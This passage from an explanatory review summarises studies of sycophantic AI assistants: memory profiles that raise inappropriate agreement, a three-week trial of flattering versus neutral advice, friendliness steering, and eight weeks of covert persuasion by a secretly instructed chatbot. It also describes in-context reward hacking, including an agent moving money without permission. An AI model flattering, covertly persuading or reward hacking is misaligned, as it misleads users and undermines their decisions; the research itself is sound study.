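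Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so adding the user's profile increased failures by nearly a third. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to whether the profile matched the person writing.

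The profile had less effect when other text separated it from the message. A profile read at the start of a conversation may therefore affect the assistant most in the first few exchanges. The models also agreed more readily with people who seemed defensive or wanted validation (34% without a profile) than with people who invited criticism (14%).

The increases are smaller than most of those Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles, but the two studies used different questions, models and graders. Meta's invented users express their tastes more clearly and consistently than real users do, and the team wrote the messages to fit them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use.

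### Why these tests cannot show drift

In both studies, the researchers prepared a fixed history or profile, added a question and collected a single answer. The comparison was fair because every model received the same text. But nobody reacted to the answers, and they never became part of the next profile. Jain's team used real conversations, but only as finished histories, and did not compare a student's third day with their fourteenth.

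Over months, the assistant's answers could affect the profile that shapes its later answers. Suppose a profile adds 7 points of inappropriate agreement, and the user's pleased replies lead the system to store further memories that add more. The total approaches 14 points if each round adds half as much as the one before, but stays below 8 if each adds a tenth as much. The effect could shrink if users get tired of the praise and say so. A fixed-context test measures only the first 7 points.

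In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described loops of this general kind as in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means that a system in training finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In the in-context version, the model's weights don't change. The results of each action return to the model as text, and it adjusts its next action to further its apparent objective, with harmful side effects.

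Pan and colleagues' best-known example is an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It rereads its earlier posts and makes the new ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They called this output refinement, because the model keeps revising what it writes. In policy refinement, the model changes its whole approach. An agent that can't pay a bill because the account is short, for example, might move money from another account without permission. They warned that tests on fixed datasets miss these effects, because the worst behaviour appears only after several rounds of feedback.

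A personal assistant with memory can have the same parts. At least one research system already updates its record of a user's tastes after each follow-up message. If Ines responds warmly to praise and coolly to questions about rent, a system like that could learn within a few weeks to avoid the subject of rent, without retraining or any effect on other users. However, Pan's experiments involved agents working on tasks and did not follow people who used an assistant for months.

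### How a correction gets lost

Memory can also introduce errors when it condenses a conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

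GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions with the whole conversation, and on 41.2% with memories from Mem0, a popular memory system. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The main cause seems to be that the extraction step keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's reply. Suppose someone says it's fine to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair, and the assistant explains why it isn't. The stored memory may record only that the user thinks it's fine. When the researchers had the assistant argue back, Mem0's rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also admitted being wrong, it fell to 6.9%. If a user accepted the assistant's objection but never said so, the memory would still contain the old opinion.

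Stored beliefs had a similar effect when they were correct. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrong, accurate memories led it to the correct answer at least 72% of the time.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to switch memory off, but this could also deprive the assistant of helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions where stored beliefs might bias the answer. The median failure rate was 97%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. These are not everyday rates, because the team searched for questions that models fail and counted a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. In a further test, the system gave the models only memories that closely resembled the question. With a strict cut-off, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

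Warnings have a similar but milder drawback. Xiang and colleagues told a model to use memories only where appropriate. When the model had the full past conversation, this instruction made it 31.6 points better at following evidence that contradicted the user's beliefs. But in every setup they tried, the instruction made it at least 13 points worse on requests that called for personal advice. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made performance worse.

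Bensal and colleagues had more success by changing what the system stores. They compared three changes to Mem0 and checked each one with a separate test of how well the system recalls facts from long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warn that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
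| Extract from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, probably because they keep both sides of a disagreement. They reduced sycophancy without harming recall, so memory doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic. But Bensal and colleagues' version can't update old summaries, and they expect it to get worse as conversations accumulate and contradict each other. When the system extracted information from the assistant's messages instead, it tended to record the assistant's objections as the user's own opinions.

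Another approach is to decide how to handle each memory separately. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks whether a memory is a belief, a preference or a fact, and whether the question needs an objective or a personal answer. The gate then keeps the memory, drops it, or rewrites it with a label such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". On factual questions, it reduced sycophancy in all four small models tested. It also preserved far more of memory's usefulness than deleting all memories did. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44% with the gate and 13.5% with no memories.

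However, it was unclear whether the gate worked better than simply labelling every memory. When a memory contradicted evidence the model had been given, all four models still followed the memory at least 70% of the time.

None of these remedies deals well with people who change. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become outdated. In one of Xiang's tests, where users had changed a preference, a memory system gave the model, Qwen3-8B, both the old and new preferences in nearly 99% of cases. The model answered correctly in only 24% of those cases.

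## Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic assistant

The memory experiments collected one answer at a time, and nobody faced the consequences of the advice. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies in which people discussed their own problems with an assistant, in one study for three weeks. The 3,075 participants, all in the United States, held 12,766 conversations. The team preregistered each study, recording its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data.

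### Sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions

All the assistants ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The team instructed the sycophantic assistant to agree with users and support their views. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tends to validate people even when not told to, so the team used a second call to a language model to remove approving phrases from each of the neutral assistant's drafts. Two of the studies added a challenging assistant, which pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

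Three short studies suggested why flattery might affect people's relationships. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. Those asked about someone close valued understanding and validation much more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued practical information. In another, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and validation, but not for information, so it was giving people what they mainly want from friends and family.

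In the last of these studies, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice about a problem, then discussed the problem with an assistant. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. The effect sizes were 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. An effect size, or $d$, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The phrase "more effortful" in the paper's title is based on this study, which measured what people expected after one conversation, not how any talk with a friend actually went.

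### Twelve conversations

For the three-week trial, the team randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic assistant, the neutral one, the challenging one, or no assistant, with about 340 people per group. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, roughly one every other day, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics that the team had designed around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistant kept no memory between conversations.

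| Outcome over the trial | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close people over the assistant | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
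| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |

The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction is what you would see if about one person in five rated their social life a point lower. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants had the same effect. You probably wouldn't notice a change that small in a friend, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

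People in the sycophantic group saw as much of others as people in the neutral group did, but enjoyed it very slightly less. If Ines were typical of them, she would still have lunch with her sister every Sunday.

The shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to turn to it as to close friends and family. Feeling understood by the assistant statistically accounted for 59% of this shift, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48% (the two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%). Greater certainty about what to do did not explain the shift.

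Three weeks of agreement left participants about as willing to admit they might be wrong as three weeks of neutral advice did. They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above specific people in their lives, but this could easily be chance. These results count against the common fear that flattery makes people arrogant. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports the opposite finding from experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. Those experiments concerned polarised political issues, where agreement may flatter people's intelligence more than it does in conversations about their sleep.

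### Why satisfaction might fall

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when an assistant understands people effortlessly, they judge their friends by a higher standard. The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the step was the gap between how well participants felt the people in their lives understood them and how well they felt the assistant did.

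The gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The paper's figures imply that each point of narrowing went with about 0.18 points less satisfaction, so the part of the effect that passes through the gap is

$$(0.56 - 0.13) \times 0.18 \approx 0.08$$

This is 41% of the total difference of 0.19 points, and the remainder was not distinguishable from zero. People were less satisfied with their social lives when the assistant came close to matching their friends at making them feel understood.

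This analysis has a problem because the gap is the difference between how understood people feel by their friends and how understood they feel by the assistant. People whose friends don't understand them will have a narrow gap, and will probably also be dissatisfied with their social life, whatever they think of the assistant. The sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap by raising its own score. A mediation analysis can make these two facts look like a chain of causes even if they are unrelated. When the team analysed feeling understood by the assistant separately, it did not explain the lower satisfaction, which is a reason to suspect that this happened.

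The team assigned the assistants at random, so the difference in satisfaction does not depend on the mediation analysis. The explanation for the difference relies on that analysis and remains a plausible guess.

### What the ratings would have shown

After each conversation, people in the sycophantic group reported feeling better and more understood than people in the other two assistant groups. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they showed none of the later benefits that often accompany feeling understood by another person, including closer relationships and more humility. The assistants also did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being, despite the sycophantic group's better mood after each session.

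If a developer had used the session surveys as its training signal, reinforcement learning would have moved the next model towards the sycophantic version, which scored best on mood, helpfulness and feeling understood. The developer would have had no reason to hesitate, because the only unfavourable result came from a question about the user's friends.

A direct vote would have given the same answer. In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two. If those proportions held when people chose between only two assistants, they would pick the sycophantic one over either of the others about 70% of the time. In the formula that reward models use, that is a lead of a little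 under one point.

People gave different reasons for choosing each assistant, which a thumbs-up would not have recorded. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective.

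Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants over the three weeks, and the rise was steeper for the sycophantic one. Neither assistant had changed or remembered anything, so the change must have come from the participants, who may have grown attached, learned what to tell the assistant, or left the topics that suited it until later. This is some evidence that using an assistant can raise people's later ratings of it, as Carroll's theory assumes. The evidence is limited to this one rating, because scores for mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

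### After a single conversation

Most other experiments on flattery measure its effects immediately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined they were someone who had been blamed on the Reddit forum that Jain's team also used, then read a reply that either endorsed or condemned that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight turns.

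Participants who got the sycophantic reply were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. They were also more convinced they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. Both effects were smaller in the real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

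Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the assistant more. In the live conversations, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again. Telling people that a reply came from a human or from an AI changed how much they trusted it but had no significant effect on how much it influenced them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one assistant in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 10% difference could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. The team did not include a neutral assistant because it had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

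Ibrahim's team, which included Cheng and Lee, later ran a study with 1,099 people, this time with a neutral version of the assistant. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the neutral one. Neither outcome measures willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it makes it more likely that much of that result came from the critical assistant. That is also awkward for developers, because people rated the critical assistant lower even though it may have made them more willing to apologise.

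Braden Hall and William Hart found a similar conflict between liking a chatbot and learning from it, in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* how 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model in its default form. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

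Users who feel they have learned something may not have, and they may write more only because they are defending themselves. Still, the choice of signal would affect which chatbot a developer picked. Ranking the chatbots by users' stated wish to return would favour the validating one, while ranking them by the number of words users typed would favour the challenging one. The default model had much the same effect as the validating chatbot on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

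### Do people want more flattery than they get?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people don't always prefer the more flattering of two assistants. If they did, training on their ratings would make assistants more and more sycophantic. In the experiment, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either without help or after a chat with an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one.

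The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by the study's measure, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while still picking up useful information.

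The more sycophantic assistant brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chat. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less keen to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker.

This does not necessarily contradict Ibrahim's study, in which 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, because the two studies compared different assistants. Ibrahim's team made their neutral assistant less validating than an ordinary one by removing its approving phrases, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic assistant was more validating than an ordinary one. Both results would follow if people approve more of an assistant as it becomes warmer than neutral, but less once it flatters them excessively. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) fits this pattern. Its participants gave an objective assistant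 an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but their ratings of the default assistant did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version tested.

On this reading, training on ratings would tend to settle at a level of flattery that people find comfortable, so another update as absurd as HH is less likely. The reading is less reassuring about the three-week trial, because if ordinary assistants are already close to the level users like best, the sycophantic group may have been getting something close to what the public gets every day. The subject probably matters too, since someone choosing investments has a reason to want the right answer, while someone who has just fallen out with a friend may mostly want company.

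### How far to trust the three-week result

Satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory measure in the trial. The four primary outcomes were preference for the assistant over people, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself favourably. Of these, only preference for the assistant differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The adjusted $p$-value for satisfaction was 0.022, but the adjustment accounted only for the number of groups compared, not the number of outcomes examined. The finding is therefore worth testing again in a trial with satisfaction as the main outcome. That trial would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, far fewer than a large chatbot company puts in an ordinary A/B test.

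It is also unclear which assistant made the difference. The published comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral groups, and people with no assistant filled in only the first and last surveys. Sycophantic advice may have made people's social lives less satisfying, or neutral advice may have made them more satisfying, for example by prompting people to see a friend's side of an argument.

Participants themselves reported both their satisfaction and the time they spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user", but the final survey came at the end of the three weeks, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted another month or disappeared within days. The shift in whom people asked for advice appeared early, which doesn't suggest a slow build-up. Other trials lasting days or weeks are relevant to duration, but few of them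 vary flattery itself.

The team found no sign that the effects were concentrated in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial was too small to provide evidence about the rare users who worry clinicians most. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, so a group of 340 would most likely include none.

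The trial differed from ordinary use in other ways. The researchers paid people to keep talking to an assistant that some might otherwise have stopped using, and gave them topics on which agreement was likely to be bad advice. Instructing a model to agree may also produce cruder flattery than months of training on ratings, which can teach it when flattery works and with whom. These differences could make the measured effect larger or smaller than the effect in everyday life. The assistant's lack of memory more likely made it smaller. Participants felt increasingly understood even though the assistant remembered nothing from earlier conversations, whereas a commercial assistant can remember a user's quarrel with a friend, ask how it ended and take the user's side again.

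## Trials of repeated use: exposure, attachment and personalisation

In the sycophancy trial, people felt more understood over the weeks, even by the neutral assistant, so flattery can't fully explain the change. Repeated use may itself change how people see an assistant.

Four other trials followed people for days or weeks, and each varied something different. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave some participants an assistant that knew things about them (*Tailored to you*, 2026). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how hard an assistant tried to befriend its users (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared ways of talking to ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla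 had an assistant argue covertly against its users' beliefs (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Memory, a survey profile, or neither | Closeness rose in every group, and personalisation did not add to it |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 4 weeks | Friendliness, subject and memory | Friendly versions lost much of their appeal while attachment to them grew |
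| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effect on loneliness, socialising or dependence |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | 8 weeks | Covert arguments, none, or one open attempt to persuade | Opinion moved by 1 percentage point covertly and 21 openly |

### Five days with and without memory

Participants in the DeepMind trial spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an assistant for advice about their relationships. One version kept no memory between sessions. Another was given a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and a third was given a profile that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality. Participants rated both personalised versions as knowing much more about them than the version without memory.

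Participants did not feel any closer to the personalised versions. Without personalisation, closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and it rose at nearly the same rate in the two personalised groups. Allowing for sampling error, neither kind of personalisation can have raised average closeness by much more than 0.3 points. Participants also came to see the assistant as more competent and useful over the week, whether or not it was personalised.

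Memory may have led people to tell the assistant more about themselves. The number of personal details in each conversation rose by 0.16 a session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory, although people with memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The result is exploratory and the difference is small. If it holds up, the effect could reinforce itself, because people who say more give the system more to remember.

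After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the assistant's advice. Remembered details can't explain this, because the memory version had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference. Jain's team suspected the same kind of instruction when they found that profiles made models more sycophantic. Willingness later rose in all three groups, and the survey group largely caught up with the control group.

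After the five days, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. Comfort did not fall in the survey group, which finished 0.30 points above the control group for asking experts and 0.25 points above it for asking friends. Only the difference for experts was statistically significant after correction.

Akbulut and colleagues think an assistant that draws on a questionnaire may feel more like a machine, and so be harder to treat as a substitute for a person. Their other measures give this little support, since the survey group felt as close to the assistant and found it as friendly as the other groups did. Because the trial measured so many outcomes, it would be sensible to wait for a second trial before designing memory systems around this finding.

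### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues wanted to turn an assistant's friendliness up and down by exact amounts, in a way that users couldn't undo by asking. They used a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour from the inside. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. At layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B, the team added a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

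$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At $\lambda = 1$ it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and expresses interest in its relationship with the user. At $\lambda = -1$ it is cold and formal.

To find $v$, the team collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking ($y_w$) and one detached ($y_d$). They left the model's weights alone and adjusted $v$ to raise

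$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid h+v)}{\pi(y_w \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_d \mid h+v)}{\pi(y_d \mid h)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a reply. The expression is positive when adding $v$ favours the warm reply over the detached one. Training also pushed for the opposite when the vector was subtracted, so a single vector works in both directions.

Simulated users asked the assistant to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. The friendliness of strongly steered versions changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, whereas that of models that had only been told to be warm or cold changed by about four points.

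However, turning up the dial also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The friendlier versions were therefore probably also more flattering, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

### Liking and attachment

British adults each talked to one of five versions, with doses from −1 to 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use an assistant with or without memory.

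After the first session, people rated the friendly versions (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from falling ratings for the friendly versions, and the rest from rising ratings for the cold ones. People never rated the friendly versions significantly more helpful.

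Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness was 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and the gap between the friendly and cold versions widened by roughly 3 points over the month. Addiction researchers distinguish between liking and wanting because people can keep wanting a drug or a bet even as they enjoy it less. In this trial, the two moved in opposite directions, though only by a few points on a 100-point scale.

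Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good instead of pausing for the weekend. The same question was now about a bigger loss, so sadness may not have built up steadily. Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Whether people came back unprompted would be a better measure, but the team scheduled every session.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. In 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the team calls a signal of dependency. Sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would show this combination by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The observed share was somewhat lower because liking and sadness usually moved in the same direction. The comparison between versions is more informative, because the team assigned them at random.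 Falling liking with rising sadness appeared in about four more people in every 100 with a friendly version than with a cold one.

At the end, people could say goodbye to the assistant before its servers shut down, or skip this and finish sooner. About 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the assistant only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly versions but also fairly common with the coldest, so friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

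Liking, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of about 0.5 and fell when the assistant became more effusive. The team scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and friendliness rose from year to year. Developers seem to have been moving towards the level that produces the most attachment, perhaps because people also like it best.

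Using a friendly version for a month had no measurable effect on people's health. The effect was 0.00 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, and 0.04 on loneliness and social connection, which could easily be chance. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal problems finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

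Because the appeal of a friendly assistant fades, ratings from new users exaggerate how much people will like it later. A developer who waited would still have chosen the friendly versions, since they were ahead even after 20 sessions. A developer who tracked signs of attachment instead would have seen the case for friendliness get stronger. Gausen described this pattern, in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

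### Repetition or personalisation?

In the month-long trial, memory also had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant, or on their emotional and social health. People did notice it, rating how well the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory moved their view of the assistant from tool towards friend by 3 points, while a friendly manner moved it by 14.

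One reason may be that a friendly assistant makes users feel known. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points higher for remembering them. Friendliness can apparently produce some of the effect that a developer might expect from a stored profile.

These results count against the idea that personalisation causes attachment, at least within a month. Personalisation could still be harmful, because memory can make an assistant's answers more sycophantic, and people can get worse advice without becoming more attached to the assistant. The memories also held much less information than those of a commercial assistant, which may include years of work, health questions and family arguments.

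The evidence that repetition is the cause is weaker, because both teams randomly assigned personalisation but not how often people used the assistant. Everyone in the DeepMind trial had five sessions, so closeness could have risen because of repeated contact, familiarity with the questionnaire, or the topics. The list of topics starts with the general qualities of a good relationship and moves on to boundaries with a particular person. If people took them in that order, later conversations would have felt more intimate anyway.

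Kirk's separate group of single-session users comes closer to a test of repeated use. A month after one conversation, people who had talked to a friendly version were no more interested in AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one. After a month of daily conversations, the difference was 6 points. But the single-session group answered after weeks without the assistant, while the daily group answered on the day of their last conversation, so the differing results could reflect how recently people had used it. A cleaner trial would randomly assign people to one, five or twenty sessions and question everyone the same number of days after their last session.

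The trials had conflicting results on whether people feel closer to an assistant over time. Closeness rose in the DeepMind trial, but in Kirk's trial people's sense that the assistant understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Both could be right, since the DeepMind trial stopped after five conversations, which is when Kirk's team took its first weekly measurement. Closeness might rise for a few days and then decline. The sycophancy trial fits this explanation less well, since its participants went on feeling more understood through 12 conversations.

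### Heavy use of ChatGPT

In a 28-day trial, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The team measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from any of these assignments. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, but participants chose how much to use it.

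The finding about heavy use is a correlation. More time with a chatbot might make someone lonelier, but lonely people also have more free evenings to talk to one. An event such as a sister moving abroad could also make someone feel worse and use the assistant more, without either change causing the other. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random. In its summary of the project, the MIT Media Lab says the study's design can't establish causation for length of use.

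Earlier accounts of the trial reported more about voice and topic. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice was associated with better emotional well-being after controlling for usage time. Such a control can create an apparent effect where none exists, because the assigned version may itself influence how long people use the chatbot. Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness but doubles everyone's time with the chatbot. People who talk for ten minutes a day by voice would then be average users, while people who type for ten minutes a day would be unusually keen ones, and perhaps lonelier to begin with. Comparing people with equal usage times would make voice appear to reduce loneliness.

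Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use in late 2024. Software checked more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user expressing affection or an assistant using a pet name. The team compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a group of "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. It also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups.

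Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional ones. In the survey, power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey included only people who noticed a pop-up on the website and chose to answer it. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some of its heaviest users.

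This analysis suggests which users a trial should study, though it can't show what heavy use causes. A trial of 981 people will include few of the most emotional users, so its averages could miss a serious effect on them.

### Do small nudges add up?

One worry about assistants people use daily is that a push too small to notice will add up over months. Velez and colleagues tested a version of this on the topic of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built a chatbot platform, gave registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then split them into three groups for eight weeks.

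One group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject, the assistant was to add a sentence or two of this argument, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

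Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert figure has a margin of error from about −2 to +4 points, so the true effect on a vote might be zero.

The effect didn't build up over time either, as weekly surveys showed no significant difference in any week and no upward trend. The team had also used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third with the highest predictions received more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not move any further.

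Fading helps to explain why repeated nudges needn't add up to much. If each weekly push has an effect $\delta$, and a share $\rho$ of the effect survives until the next week, then after $n$ weeks the total is

$$\delta\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{n-1}) = \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}$$

The team had earlier asked participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 84% of it survived each week. At that rate, eight weekly conversations would have less than five times the effect of one, and the total would never exceed about 6.4 times the effect of one, however many weeks they continued.

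However, the trial tested accumulation only at a very low dose. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about two of them. The assistant never mentioned it to four in ten people, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the team measured its effect straight afterwards, while many people had heard their last covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the last day, the covert effect was about 0.10. The team ran that comparison after seeing the results, and those people may have differed from the rest.

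So the trial is good evidence against assuming that a hidden instruction will slowly change what a population thinks. It is much weaker evidence about flattery or friendliness, which can occur in conversations on any subject. The covert assistant exposed the average person to its influence about once a month, but an assistant that is always encouraging does so with nearly every reply. Kirk's friendly versions also had this constant exposure, and the attachment they produced lasted through four weeks of use.

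In the final survey, users rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they had sent about as many messages as the control group. A developer who looked only at use during those eight weeks would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Paid users, assigned topics and missing comparisons

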